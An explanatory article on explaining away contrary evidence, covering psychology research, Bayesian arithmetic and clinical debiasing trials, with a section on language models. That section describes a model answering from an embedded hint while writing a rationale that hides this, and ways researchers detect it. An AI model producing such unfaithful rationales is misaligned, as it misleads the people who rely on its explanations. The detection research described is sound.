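# Language models explaining away evidence that conflicts with their verdict

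## What explaining away evidence means, and when it is justified

Explaining away evidence means keeping a conclusion by interpreting or excusing the facts against it in a way those facts do not justify. Psychologists and historians have documented people doing this in classrooms, laboratories and hospitals. Language models do it too. These programs, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which enables them to answer questions, diagnose patients from written cases and carry out research. A model can settle on an answer, ignore the evidence against it and still produce a convincing justification.

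In an invented example of explaining away, a seventy-year-old man who smokes heavily comes to hospital breathless and with swollen ankles, and the doctor diagnoses heart failure. The laboratory then reports a normal level of BNP, a hormone that the heart releases under strain. BNP is usually high in heart failure and usually normal when a lung problem is causing the breathlessness. The doctor writes: "Typical heart failure. Normal BNP is probably a laboratory error. Continue treatment."

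The doctor may be right, since laboratories do make mistakes, but has given no reason to think that this laboratory made one with this sample. The doctor's verdict is heart failure. A verdict here means any answer, diagnosis or recommendation that a person or model has settled on. The normal BNP is contrary evidence, meaning a finding that is more likely if the verdict is false than if it is true. The doctor's stated reasons are a rationale. Models also write rationales, sometimes before the verdict and sometimes after it, and the step-by-step text a model writes before its final answer is called its chain of thought. Nobody could tell from the three sentences in the notes whether the doctor is defending a conclusion, does not know what a normal BNP implies, or has good grounds to distrust the sample.

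### Responses to contrary evidence

*The Role of Anomalous Data in Knowledge Acquisition* (Chinn and Brewer, 1993) sorts the ways scientists and science students react to data their theory cannot explain into seven types. The person gives up the core of the theory only in the last. The table pairs one of the paper's examples of each type with the form it might take with the breathless patient.

| Response | Example from science or the classroom | The same response to the normal BNP |
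|---|---|---|
| Ignore the data | Paleontologists discussed mass extinctions at a conference without mentioning the iridium layer that pointed to a meteor | The notes omit the result |
| Reject the data | Astronomers blamed Galileo's first observations on the telescope | "Laboratory error" |
| Exclude the data from the theory's scope | Children who thought that blocks balance in the middle declared the unevenly weighted ones impossible to balance | "The test is meant for sudden breathlessness, and his came on slowly" |
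| Hold the data in abeyance | Astronomers left the oddities of Mercury's orbit for Newtonian physics to solve one day | "Reason for normal BNP unclear, review later" |
| Reinterpret the data | A child who expected a balance to tip, and saw it stay level, decided that both weights were too light | "BNP runs low in obese patients" |
| Change the edges of the theory | An opponent of Galileo granted that the moon had mountains but set them inside a perfect crystal sphere | "He has the kind of heart failure that leaves BNP normal" |
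| Change the theory | Chemists gave up phlogiston, one by one, for Lavoisier's oxygen | "This is lung disease" |

For a doctor whose diagnosis conflicts with a test result, Chinn and Brewer's seven responses reduce to five. The doctor can ignore the result, reject it as an error, reinterpret it (which includes limiting the test's scope and patching the diagnosis), suspend judgement, or revise the diagnosis. Chinn and Brewer derive their list from the decisions that anyone facing such data must make: whether to believe the data, whether and how to explain them, and whether to change the theory. Someone who rejects or reinterprets the data at least leaves a written excuse that a reader can check, while someone who ignores them leaves nothing. Chinn and Brewer (1998) tested the list in *An Empirical-Test of a Taxonomy of Responses to Anomalous Data in Science*. It largely held up, though they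 added an eighth response, professing uncertainty about whether the data are valid.

People often reject sound data. In a 1982 study that Chinn and Brewer describe, Pickering and Monts looked at undergraduates whose chemistry experiments had given correct results that contradicted their beliefs. Among them, 45% declared their own data wrong, and nearly half of that group could name no specific fault in the method. In another classroom, pupils who believed that a light bulb uses up electric current saw meters on either side of a bulb show the same current. Many blamed the apparatus, and some also proposed changing the bulb and the battery, which would have been a fair test of the excuse. Another student read findings designed to contradict the meteor theory of mass extinctions, wrote that they proved the theory further, and rated the theory higher than before.

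Research on medical students produced a longer list. Feltovich, Coulson and Spiro (2001) described "knowledge shields", mental manoeuvres that learners use to rationalise a faulty belief in the face of contrary evidence without really changing it. Hoffman and Feltovich (2010) report in *Accelerated Proficiency and Facilitated Retention* that 23 shields have been identified. According to the notes to the Precision Performance podcast, a secondary source, these include playing down the relevance of the evidence, arguing from authority, using bad analogies, pleading a special case, and claiming that a principle applies only in limited cases.

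Shields protect beliefs that are too simple, and Hoffman and Feltovich regard oversimplifying as an inevitable stage of learning anything complex. In an example from the same research programme, many students believed that the heart fails because its muscle fibres have stretched too far to contract with enough force. Feltovich, Spiro and Coulson (1991), in *Learning, Teaching and Testing for Complex Conceptual Understanding*, traced this error to four smaller misconceptions, each of which made the others easier to believe, and found that medical textbooks often favoured the wrong account. Students thought the enlarged heart of a patient with heart failure confirmed their belief. But the heart enlarges as a consequence of failing, so the correct account also predicts enlargement, and seeing it gives no reason to prefer either account. To decide between them, a student would need discriminating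 evidence, meaning a result that would differ depending on which account is true.

Holding on to a theory despite conflicting evidence is often sensible. Physicists ignore reports of perpetual motion machines and lose nothing by it. Chinn and Brewer quote the physicist Richard Muller's estimate that a scientist who dismisses every claim of a great new discovery out of hand will be right 95% of the time. *Cognitive Rigidity*, from the medical education site LITFL, similarly argues that clinicians who threw out their picture of a situation at the first anomaly would probably end up understanding it worse. So whether someone is justified in keeping a verdict against the evidence depends on how much that evidence should have counted.

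### How large a discount the facts allow

Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability that governs how a belief should change with new evidence, gives an answer in numbers. With two competing diagnoses, A and B, its most convenient form uses odds:

P(A | result) / P(B | result) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(result | A) / P(result | B)]

The vertical bar means "given". The left side is the odds of A against B after the result is known. The first bracket is the odds before the result, and the second is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if A is true divided by its probability if B is true.

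Suppose that either heart failure or lung disease must be the cause. Before the blood test, the doctor gives heart failure a probability of 0.8 and lung disease 0.2, which is odds of 4 to 1. Suppose also that a normal BNP result has a probability of 0.09 in heart failure and 0.9 in lung disease (round figures, chosen for the arithmetic). If the result is normal, the likelihood ratio is 0.09/0.9, or 0.1. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives odds of 0.4 to 1. The probability of heart failure is then 0.4/1.4, or about 0.29, so the doctor's favoured diagnosis is now less likely than lung disease.

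Now let in the excuse. Suppose that the test fails with probability *e*, because someone mislabelled the tube or left it too long in the warm, and that a failed test comes back normal half the time whatever the patient has. The two probabilities become:

P(result | A) = 0.09(1 − *e*) + 0.5*e*

P(result | B) = 0.9(1 − *e*) + 0.5*e*

As *e* grows, the two get closer and the result becomes weaker evidence. For the doctor to still believe in heart failure with a probability of, say, 0.7, the odds must be 7 to 3. Putting these odds on the left of the rule and solving gives *e* ≈ 0.68, so the test would have to fail about two times in three. Even a probability of 0.5 would require a failure rate of about 26%.

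Laboratories keep records of test failures. If the true failure rate were 2%, the probability of heart failure after the result would be 0.31, close to the 0.29 calculated by ignoring test failures. The doctor was justified in discounting the result, but by much less than the notes imply.

A surprising result is itself a sign that something went wrong, but the calculation already includes this. Before the test, a doctor with these beliefs would expect a normal result from about 25% of working tests and 50% of failed ones, so the normal result roughly doubles the chance of a failure, from 2% to 4%. To stay at 0.7, the doctor would have to be about 81% sure that this particular test had failed. People seem to move rather easily from a small chance of error to confidence that a particular result is wrong. In experiments by Gorman that Chinn and Brewer report, participants trying to discover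 a hidden rule heard that there was a 20% chance of error in the data that contradicted their guess. They often rejected those data outright, apparently assuming that whatever contradicted them was part of the erroneous 20%.

The same arithmetic applies to the other excuses. Obesity does lower BNP. If the patient is obese, and a normal result turns up in 30% of obese people with heart failure (another invented figure) while the figure for lung disease stays at 90%, the likelihood ratio rises to one third and the probability of heart failure ends at 0.57. This reinterpretation is legitimate because it rests on a fact about the patient that anyone can verify. The claim that he has the kind of heart failure that leaves BNP normal is weaker than it sounds, because those patients are already included in the figure of 0.09, and a doctor who brings them up again to soften the result counts them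 twice.

Someone with strong enough grounds for a verdict can keep it without explaining away contrary evidence. If the doctor had been 99% sure of heart failure on good grounds, the normal BNP would have lowered that to 91%, and it would be reasonable to continue treatment while taking the result at face value. But contrary findings add up. If the doctor starts at 80%, as before, two independent findings of that strength would lower the probability of heart failure to about 4%, and the doctor would have to explain away both to keep the diagnosis.

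A weakness of this method is that anyone can rescue a verdict by choosing a generous *e* after seeing the result, and the rule does nothing to prevent this. Fixing the figures beforehand or taking them from records helps, but testing the excuse helps more. Here, the doctor can take a second blood sample. If the first test failed and the man has heart failure, the repeat should show a high BNP, whereas lung disease predicts another normal result. Suspending judgement and repeating the test is a good response to an unwelcome result, provided that the doctor does repeat it.

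Statisticians use "explaining away" in a separate, technical sense, to mean a valid inference in Bayesian networks (diagrams of how uncertain events depend on one another). When either of two independent causes could have produced an observed effect, learning that one was present makes the other less probable. Wet grass suggests rain, for example, but less strongly once someone finds that a sprinkler was running. Similarly, if the laboratory confirmed that it had spoiled the sample, the doctor could justifiably return to 0.8. The fault in the notes is assuming another cause without checking for it.

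### Ignorance, bias and unfaithful rationales

A doctor might also write "probably a laboratory error" because they never learned what BNP measures, in which case they need to be taught. One way to tell ignorance from the defence of a verdict is to see how the same person reads the same kind of evidence when they have no favoured belief to defend. Deanna Kuhn did something close to this in a 1989 study that Chinn and Brewer recount. A ninth-grade girl looked at records in which colds came and went regardless of which candy bar children had eaten. She correctly concluded that the candy made no difference, so she evidently knew how to read the pattern. But when she saw the same pattern for mustard, which she already believed caused colds, she pointed to the two cases where a cold had followed and ignored the two where none had.

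Bias and lack of knowledge are not always easy to separate. The students who misunderstood heart failure lacked knowledge, and their existing beliefs made the gap harder to fill. Researchers also disagree about how much diagnostic error each causes. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* (Martínez and Martínez, 2026) cites reviews that rank premature closure and related biases above gaps in knowledge as causes of error. *The Causes of Errors in Clinical Reasoning* (Norman, Monteiro and colleagues, 2016) objects that much of the evidence for bias comes from psychology undergraduates answering commonsense questions that require no expertise.

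Premature closure means accepting a diagnosis before checking it adequately. Anchoring and confirmation bias can both lead to it and sustain it. Anchoring is giving too much weight to the first information or hypothesis, and confirmation bias is seeking or reading evidence in favour of a hypothesis already held. Martínez and Martínez place anchoring at the moment when a person first takes in and weighs information, and confirmation bias in the search and interpretation that follow. Either bias can leave a person holding a first impression despite evidence against it. Martínez and Martínez criticise a recent experiment which showed that a diagnosis suggested by the patient sways doctors, but which could not distinguish the two biases because it did not record what the doctors suspected beforehand. The distinction matters for debiasing, which is any instruction, procedure or training meant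 to reduce a systematic error of judgement, because a remedy for one bias may do little for the other.

In language models, motivated reasoning is different from unfaithful reasoning. Motivated reasoning is reasoning shaped by the conclusion it is meant to reach. Applied to a model, the term describes a pattern in what the model does and implies nothing about feelings. A rationale is faithful to the degree that it reports what produced the answer. Suppose a model reasons in its chain of thought that the clinical picture is so typical of heart failure that the normal BNP must be an error. If that step led to the answer, the chain of thought is a faithful record of bad reasoning. Now suppose the question contains a hint, which is added text that points towards an answer, such as "a cardiologist suspects heart failure". If the model answers "heart failure" because of the hint but writes a rationale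 about swollen ankles, the rationale is unfaithful even if every statement in it is true.

A careful reader can catch the first fault by comparing the text with the case, but reading is not enough to catch the second. To detect that one, researchers can remove the hint and see whether the answer changes. They can also train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property, such as the answer the model is heading towards, from the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text).

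They can also try to remove the fault through training. Fine-tuning continues training an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many answers, a scoring rule rewards some of them, and training makes the rewarded kind more likely. Much depends on what the rule scores. If it scores only the final diagnosis, a rationale that dismisses the BNP and happens to reach the right disease gets the same reward as one that weighed it properly.

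## Doctors and students who form a wrong diagnosis early

Researchers can induce a wrong first diagnosis by adding one misleading fact to a written case. Mamede, van Gog and colleagues (2014), in *Why do doctors make mistakes?*, call this fact a salient distracting feature. It catches doctors' attention because they strongly associate it with a particular disease, but it is unrelated to the patient's illness. Each case comes in three versions, with the feature at the beginning, at the end or left out, so any difference in diagnoses between versions must come from the feature or its position. *Bias Sensitivity in Diagnostic Decision-Making* later used cases of this kind to compare ChatGPT with residents, who are qualified doctors training in a specialty.

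Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, used the method to test how a distractor affects the way people read the rest of a case. If people accept the diagnosis it suggests and stop weighing alternatives, which is premature closure, they should read faster. If the distractor instead makes them weigh two competing diagnoses, they should read more slowly.

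Fifty-eight fourth-year medical students in the United Arab Emirates each diagnosed 12 vignettes based on real patients, four in each version, with no case repeated. The history, physical examination and laboratory results appeared on successive screens, and the computer recorded how long the student spent on each screen.

One vignette describes a 45-year-old lawyer who blames stress for persistent pain in his upper abdomen. As a distractor, the vignette mentions that he had surgery for prostate cancer five years earlier and that nobody has recently checked whether the disease is active. The history also includes impotence and considerable drinking. The examination finds spider naevi (small clusters of blood vessels in the skin), a liver with an irregular surface, swollen ankles and shrunken testicles. Blood tests show raised liver enzymes and bilirubin.

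The correct diagnosis is cirrhosis, or scarring of the liver. But a student who suspects that the cancer has returned can explain much of this. Cancer that has spread to the liver can also make its surface irregular and cause abnormal blood test results, and impotence is common after prostate surgery. The spider naevi are harder to explain this way, and together with the drinking they point to chronic liver disease. Judges who scored the answers counted "recurrent prostate cancer" as an error caused by the distractor.

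### Errors and reading time

The table shows the students' results beside those of the 72 residents in Rotterdam whom Mamede and colleagues had tested earlier. Accuracy is an average score, where 1 means every diagnosis was correct.

| Position of the distractor | Students' accuracy | Share of students' answers naming the distractor's disease | Students' reading time (seconds per word) | Residents' accuracy on complex cases |
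|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| End | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Beginning | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.18 |

An early distractor cut the students' accuracy by about 60%, and only early distractors reliably shortened their reading time. On the examination screen, reading time fell from 0.49 to 0.41 seconds per word, or from about 16 to 13.5 seconds for a passage as long as the lawyer's examination (33 words).

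Al Essa and colleagues conclude that premature closure, which earlier researchers had only inferred, can be observed directly. But they grant in their discussion that confirmation bias could produce the same speed, since a student who reads only to check a favoured diagnosis may also read quickly. Hurried reading also seems to explain only a small part of the errors, because a distractor at the end misled students almost as often as one at the beginning, although by then they had read the rest of the case at close to normal speed.

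The instructions may also have made students more likely to stop at the first plausible answer, as Al Essa and colleagues acknowledge. Students were asked to imagine a busy emergency room near the end of a shift, to work as quickly as possible without compromising accuracy, and to remember that the first impression is often correct. They received the same instructions for all three versions, so the instructions alone cannot explain the differences between versions.

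Lack of knowledge may also explain the students' errors. Even without a distractor they scored only 0.27, so many of them probably did not know what the decisive findings meant. Al Essa and colleagues stress this explanation, citing their earlier experiments in which biasing information did not worsen the diagnoses of doctors who knew the findings that distinguish look-alike diseases.

An eye-tracking experiment gives more reason to doubt that people err because they skip contrary evidence. In *Selective processing of clinical information related to correct and incorrect diagnoses*, Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2024) gave 19 residents 12 cases, each with a provisional diagnosis supposedly from a colleague. Half of these suggestions were wrong. Residents diagnosed 57% of cases correctly after a right suggestion and 20% after a wrong one. Two doctors had already marked the passages that pointed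 only to the correct diagnosis, and the eye-tracker measured how long each resident looked at them.

Residents who received a wrong suggestion and ended with a wrong diagnosis looked at those passages for 3.9 seconds on average, as long as residents did when the suggestion was right. Residents who overturned a wrong suggestion looked for 6.3 seconds. So those who erred had seen the contrary evidence but did not give it the extra attention that went with a correction. Staal and colleagues think it more likely that knowledge guided where residents looked than that looking longer produced the right answer, but their experiment cannot settle this, and only 22 of its observations were successful corrections.

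### Whether a rational diagnostician would have been misled

Geoff Norman, whose doubts about the evidence for bias came up earlier, replied to the student experiment in *The stories the data can tell* (Norman, 2026). He points out that, to the person reading the case, a distractor is just another clinical fact, and a man who has had prostate cancer is more likely than other men to have it again. A program that applied Bayes' rule to the vignettes would also shift towards the wrong diagnosis when the distractor was present. Norman used an AI to model a Bayesian diagnosis of the cirrhosis case and reports that the result confirmed his argument.

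The reply explains why students named the disease suggested by the distractor more often wherever the distractor appeared. It also shows how the experiment differs from a clinic, where a history of cancer sometimes points to the correct diagnosis. The researchers chose only cases in which the conspicuous fact was irrelevant, so someone who gives such facts their proper weight may do well with patients in general and still fail on these 12 cases.

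But the argument shows only which way a rational diagnostician's judgement should shift, and the size of the shift matters just as much. Suppose the lawyer has either cirrhosis or cancer in the liver, with initial odds of 2 to 1 in favour of cirrhosis. Suppose also that the examination findings are six times as probable with cirrhosis, and a history of prostate cancer is five times as probable with cancer in the liver (all invented figures). Without the history, the odds of cirrhosis are 2 × 6, or 12 to 1, a probability of 92%. With the history, they are 2 × 6 × 1/5, or 2.4 to 1, a probability of 71%. The history, which is the distractor here, rightly lowers the probability of cirrhosis, but anyone who must name one disease should still choose cirrhosis. A strong enough distractor or weak enough examination findings would reverse that. Norman's reply gives no figures for the strength of the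 evidence, so it does not show how many of the students' errors a rational diagnostician would have made.

Bayesian reasoning also can't explain an effect of order. Multiplying the same numbers in a different order gives the same product, so a Bayesian who reads the whole case should reach the same answer whatever order the facts come in. Norman concedes this and calls the effect of order small. It was small in the student data, where the difference in accuracy between early and late distractors was not statistically significant, but it was large among the residents. Mamede and colleagues found that moving the distractor from the end of a complex case to the beginning halved the residents' accuracy, from 0.36 to 0.18. A distractor at the end had no reliable effect on them. This is hard to reconcile with Norman's account, because a fact that should change a rational doctor's diagnosis should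 do so from either position.

### Neutral findings read as support

An early diagnosis could have this effect by changing how doctors interpret later information. Psychologists call this predecisional information distortion, which means that people who have not yet made a final decision evaluate new information in favour of whichever option is leading. To measure it, researchers need to know how someone with no favourite would evaluate the same information.

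Nurek and Kostopoulou (2016), in *What You Find Depends on How You Measure It*, describe the usual procedure, called the stepwise evolution of preference. In one of their two cases, a breathless patient has either heart failure or chronic lung disease. The doctor first reads three findings that strongly favour one disease, which is chosen at random, and marks on a scale which disease seems more likely. The doctor then reads four more findings, one at a time, that were selected because they support both diseases equally. After each, the doctor rates which disease the finding favours and then updates the overall judgement.

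A control group rates the same findings, but each finding appears to concern a different patient, so the group can't come to favour a diagnosis. Distortion is the gap between a doctor's rating and the control group's average. It is positive when the doctor's rating leans further than that average towards the diagnosis the doctor favoured just before seeing the finding.

With a single scale running from one disease to the other, this gap cannot show whether the doctor is strengthening the leader or weakening its rival. Researchers therefore introduced separate scales, from "no support" to "strong support", for each disease:

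strengthening the leader = doctor's rating for the leader − control average for the leader

weakening the rival = control average for the rival − doctor's rating for the rival

Suppose the control doctors rate a finding 5 out of 10 for both heart failure and lung disease. A doctor who leans towards heart failure and rates the finding 6 for heart failure and 5 for lung disease has strengthened the leading diagnosis by one point. Another doctor with the same leaning who rates it 5 and 4 has weakened the rival diagnosis by one point. Their answers could look identical on the single scale.

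Nurek and Kostopoulou tested whether the choice of scale changes the reasoning it is meant to measure. They asked 50 British family doctors to think aloud by telephone while working through the cases, 25 with the single scale and 25 with the separate ones. The two groups spoke in support of their leading diagnosis about equally often, for 64% and 68% of findings. But doctors spoke against the trailing diagnosis for 7% of findings with the single scale and 26% with the separate scales. The separate scales also raised the share of findings that doctors said did not support their leading diagnosis, from 3% to 14%.

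This may be because asking about each disease separately draws attention to both, or because a scale with "no support" at one end prompts negative answers. Either way, a researcher who used only separate scales would conclude that doctors often disparage the rival diagnosis, without realising that the questions had contributed to this.

The ratings were distorted by 1.24 points on the single 21-point scale. On the separate scales, doctors strengthened the leading diagnosis by 0.71 points and weakened its rival by 0.63, but both figures fell just short of statistical significance in this small group. In an earlier study of 96 doctors, which Nurek and Kostopoulou reanalyse, distortion of the leading diagnosis was smaller (0.34) but statistically reliable, and distortion of the rival was similar (0.69).

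The doctors' spoken reasons only partly revealed this. In the separate-scales group, when a doctor's rating weakened the rival, the doctor spoke against the rival 38% of the time and said that the finding supported it another 43% of the time. When the rating didn't weaken the rival, the doctor spoke against it 9% of the time. A doctor can say that a finding fits lung disease and still give it a 4 where unbiased colleagues would give it a 5. A reader of the transcript would have trouble noticing such a small discount, even though several in a row could decide the diagnosis.

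Norman's objection is weaker against this method. A doctor who already favours heart failure should end up more confident of it than a doctor who does not, but the likelihood ratio of a new finding does not depend on those prior odds. But findings can interact. Swollen ankles may mean something different in a patient with a known heart murmur, and the control doctors see each finding on its own. Some of what the method counts as distortion could therefore be sensible interpretation.

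### Confidence in the first diagnosis

If an early diagnosis distorts how doctors interpret later information, doctors who are surer of it might be expected to distort that information more. *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning* (Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues, 2022) reports three online experiments with family doctors in England. The original aim was to test whether a list of possible diagnoses would make the doctors less certain. The list had no consistent effect, but how certain the doctors were predicted what they did next.

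In the second experiment, 248 doctors read brief descriptions of patients with chest pain or constipation, named a diagnosis and rated their certainty from 0 to 10. They could then request up to seven more pieces of information, which the researchers had designed to be uninformative, and rate how strongly each supported their diagnosis. Each extra point of initial certainty was associated with about 8% fewer requests, support ratings half a point higher, 32% lower odds of changing the diagnosis, and slightly fewer alternative diagnoses listed at the end. Greater certainty was associated with fewer changes of diagnosis in all three experiments.

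Doctors who scored higher on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking asked for more information, but they did not rate that information as less favourable to their diagnosis and were no more likely to change their minds. Doctors who look for more evidence may not read it more impartially.

Kourtidis and colleagues write that high certainty "led to" these behaviours, but their design cannot show causation because they measured certainty and did not manipulate it. A doctor may be certain because the case is typical or because they have long experience with the disease, and either is a good reason to ask for less information and keep the diagnosis.

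Their measure of biased evaluation is also weaker than the one Nurek and Kostopoulou used, because it treats higher ratings of support as a sign of bias without comparing them with the ratings of doctors who had no favoured diagnosis. The supposedly neutral items included the absence of blood in the stool. Doctors without the list rated the items 7.29 out of 10 for support in the version of the constipation case that suggested irritable bowel syndrome, and 3.16 in the version that suggested bowel cancer. Some of that difference is surely justified, since a patient with no blood in the stool is somewhat less likely to have bowel cancer. The analysis did allow for the seriousness of the diagnosis, so this problem may not account for the association, but it shows how hard it is to construct a finding that is neutral for everyone.

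In Staal and colleagues' experiment, residents who were misled by a wrong suggestion reported 67% confidence on average, the same as those who accepted a correct one.

### Reviewers who know how the case ended

Hospitals usually look for bias after something has gone wrong, when a reviewer reads the notes and decides which reasoning errors they contain. *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?* (Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues, 2017) tested whether such reviewers agree. The study recruited 37 physicians from the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine, who should know the common biases well. Each physician read eight ambiguous cases and chose from a list the biases that the diagnosing doctor had shown. The ending implied that the diagnosis was correct in half of the cases and wrong in the other half.

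Reviewers found an average of 1.75 biases in a case when the ending implied a correct diagnosis and 3.45 when it implied an error. They reported individual biases 73% to 125% more often when the ending implied an error. Jason Frank summarises the study in *#KeyLIMEPodcast 109*, written for a medical education podcast whose co-host Jonathan Sherbino co-wrote the study. Frank reports that 8% of reviewers thought a diagnostic error had occurred when the outcome fitted the original diagnosis, compared with 60% when it did not.

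The reviewers also failed to agree on which biases were present. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when reviewers agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa ranged from 0.000 to 0.044 for the individual biases. Suppose two reviewers each detect anchoring in 40% of cases. They would agree 52% of the time if they chose the cases at random, and only 54% of the time with a kappa of 0.044. According to Frank's summary, the researchers acknowledged limitations including the small sample, cases that may have lacked detail, and the vague definitions of biases in the literature.

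Zwaan and colleagues attribute the influence of the ending to hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to believe it was more predictable than it was. *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error* warns that reviewers of real cases overestimate how probable the correct diagnosis looked at the time.

Norman, who also co-wrote the study, might have defended the reviewers as he later defended the students. If biased reasoning causes errors, an error is evidence of biased reasoning. Suppose 30% of diagnoses involve a certain bias, which raises the chance of error from 20% to 40%. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the bias was present is 46% after an error and 24% after a correct diagnosis. With these invented figures, a rational reviewer would report the bias almost twice as often after an error as after a correct diagnosis, much as the real reviewers did.

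This defence does not justify the label, however, because a reviewer who infers bias from the error cannot then use the bias to explain the error. It also doesn't explain why the reviewers disagreed. If they were detecting something in the doctor's reasoning, they should have tended to detect the same thing.

Reviewers looking for bias in a doctor's notes or a model's chain of thought should judge the reasoning before they learn whether the answer was right. The sample should include reasoning that led to correct answers as well as wrong ones, since a flaw that is equally common in both groups cannot explain the errors. Staal and colleagues criticise earlier research on diagnostic error for often examining only the cases that went wrong. Reviewers should also agree on what counts as a bias before they start, and someone should check that they all apply the definition the same way.

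Even reviewers who agree may be unable to tell bias from ignorance by reading alone. For the lawyer with cirrhosis, a better test would be to ask students who had not heard about his prostate cancer what spider naevi and a history of heavy drinking suggest. If these students also missed liver disease, the students who blamed the cancer may not have known what these findings suggest.

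## Trials of debiasing in medicine

A student who attributes the signs of cirrhosis to an old cancer might need a warning about first impressions or a lesson on what spider naevi mean. Researchers disagree about which would help more because they disagree about what causes such errors.

The emergency physician Pat Croskerry and others trace many diagnostic errors to biased thinking. Croskerry has catalogued 32 biases that can arise in diagnosis and proposed that students who learn early to monitor their own thinking will be less prone to them. Because these biases are not specific to any one disease, training in them should, if Croskerry is right, improve diagnosis even of diseases the training never mentioned. Medical schools still teach this account. In *Cognitive Errors and Debiasing*, a lecture for first-year residents, Ginsburg (2025) attributes medical errors largely to "errors of cognition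 rather than lack of knowledge".

Geoff Norman, Henk Schmidt and Sílvia Mamede think doctors err mainly because they do not know well enough which findings distinguish similar diseases. If so, warnings about bias should do little to prevent errors, and prompts to reflect should help only people who already have the relevant knowledge. Teaching those findings should help only with the diseases it covers.

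### Teaching clinicians to recognise biases

A cognitive forcing strategy is a rule that doctors learn to catch a particular bias, such as always looking for a second injury after finding the first. Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues (2014) tested whether teaching such rules reduces errors, in *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*. They studied 191 final-year medical students on a four-week emergency medicine rotation in Canada. In the first week, 145 students attended a 90-minute seminar with practice cases and feedback, while the other 46 had the time for private study.

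The seminar covered two biases. Search satisficing means that a doctor stops looking after finding one diagnosis and so misses a second. Availability bias means judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, which favours common diseases over rare ones. More than three weeks later, six cases in the students' final examination tested for these biases. For example, one X-ray showed both a broken bone in the hand and a dislocated fingertip, and another showed a lung abscess that students could mistake for pneumonia. Two cases had only one diagnosis, to check whether the seminar had made students search too much.

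| Result | Trained students | Untrained students |
|---|---|---|
| Looked for a second diagnosis when there was one | 52% | 48% |
| Got it right, among those who looked | 54% | 48% |
| Named a second diagnosis when there was none | 64% | 77% |
| Gave the correct but uncommon diagnosis | 45% | 45% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. In both groups, students were more likely to add a second diagnosis in cases without one than to look for one in cases that had one. The students seem to have been willing to search but unable to recognise what they saw.

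The trial was small. It had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 20 percentage points, but could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Sherbino and colleagues also did not assign students at random. They trained the first eight groups to take the rotation and used the next three as controls. They suggest that novices may be the wrong people to train, because the strategies target errors of fast, intuitive thinking and novices may not yet have enough experience to diagnose intuitively.

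At least one later trial found that training helped. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial in which Jenkins taught mental health professionals about cognitive errors and ways to counter them. Those trained made fewer errors than untrained colleagues on written cases designed to provoke specific biases. The trial covered only bipolar disorder in children, so it doesn't show whether the skill carries over to other diagnoses, as Croskerry's account predicts.

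Chew and colleagues tested a checklist called TWED in two studies, with one positive and one null result, according to *Educational strategies in the health professions to mitigate cognitive and implicit bias* (Thompson, Bujalka and colleagues, 2023). The checklist reminds students to consider threats to the patient, what else the problem could be, the evidence, and their own state of mind. In the first study, 21 students who had the checklist and a tutorial on biases averaged 18.5 marks on a test, against 12.5 for 19 students without them. But students earned marks for thinking of a second, more serious diagnosis, which the first two items of the checklist tell them to do.

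The second study, with 88 students, used a test closer to the problem of explaining away evidence. Students saw a possible diagnosis, then a further fact about the patient, and judged how much more or less likely the fact made the diagnosis. Those who had learned the checklist scored 18.65 out of 30 and the others 18.15, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019) randomly assigned volunteer practising doctors in Britain, Ireland and North America to diagnose misleading cases with or without a forcing tool called SLOW. The tool did not reduce errors, as Monash Health's *Cognitive Bias Scoping Review* (2020) also notes. This counts against the idea that debiasing strategies fail only because researchers mostly test them on novices.

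Some reviewers are more optimistic. Ludolph and Schulz (2018), in *Debiasing health-related judgments and decision making*, judged most of the interventions they reviewed to be at least partly successful, and Ginsburg writes that research on training is mixed but tends to show a benefit "over a variety of outcome measures". But results can depend heavily on the measure. Lambe, O'Reilly and colleagues (2016), in *Dual-process cognitive interventions to enhance diagnostic reasoning*, reviewed six studies of courses on diagnostic reasoning. Researchers found improvement in all three studies that measured how students thought about diagnosis or what they knew about biases, but no significant effect in the three that measured diagnostic accuracy, reliance on mental shortcuts, or the ability to spot errors in test cases.

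Forcing strategies seem to work better when doctors receive them as instructions during the case. In two studies that Lambe and colleagues reviewed, participants who had to consider alternative diagnoses were more accurate than those who went with their first impression or had no special instructions. Researchers have since tried similar prompts on language models. In a third study, doctors improved when they reconsidered a case after removing a misleading detail, but warning them that cases might contain misleading details had no effect. In ordinary practice, doctors aren't told which detail to remove.

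### Following a reflective procedure

Mamede and Schmidt developed a more elaborate instruction of this kind, called deliberate reflection. *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis* (Kuhn, Mamede and colleagues, 2022) sets out its steps. A doctor reads the case and states a diagnosis, then goes back to the case and lists the findings that support the diagnosis, those that oppose it, and those that should be present if it were true but are absent. The doctor does the same for one or more alternatives, then ranks all the diagnoses by likelihood.

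The table applies the procedure to the invented patient with breathlessness, swollen ankles and a normal BNP. In this example, his chest X-ray also shows no fluid and his doctor hears no wheeze.

| Step | Heart failure (first diagnosis) | Lung disease (alternative) |
|---|---|---|
| Findings for | Breathlessness, swollen ankles | Breathlessness, heavy smoking, normal BNP |
| Findings against | Normal BNP | Swollen ankles, unless the lung disease has strained his heart |
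| Expected but absent | Fluid on the X-ray | Wheeze |
| Rank | Second | First |

The third step identifies missing findings, a kind of contrary evidence that is especially easy to overlook because it often leaves no trace in the notes. The procedure also makes the BNP result hard to ignore. But a doctor can still list the result under "findings against", call it a laboratory error and rank heart failure first, because none of the steps specifies how much each finding should count. A doctor who has never learned what BNP measures will not know where to list the result.

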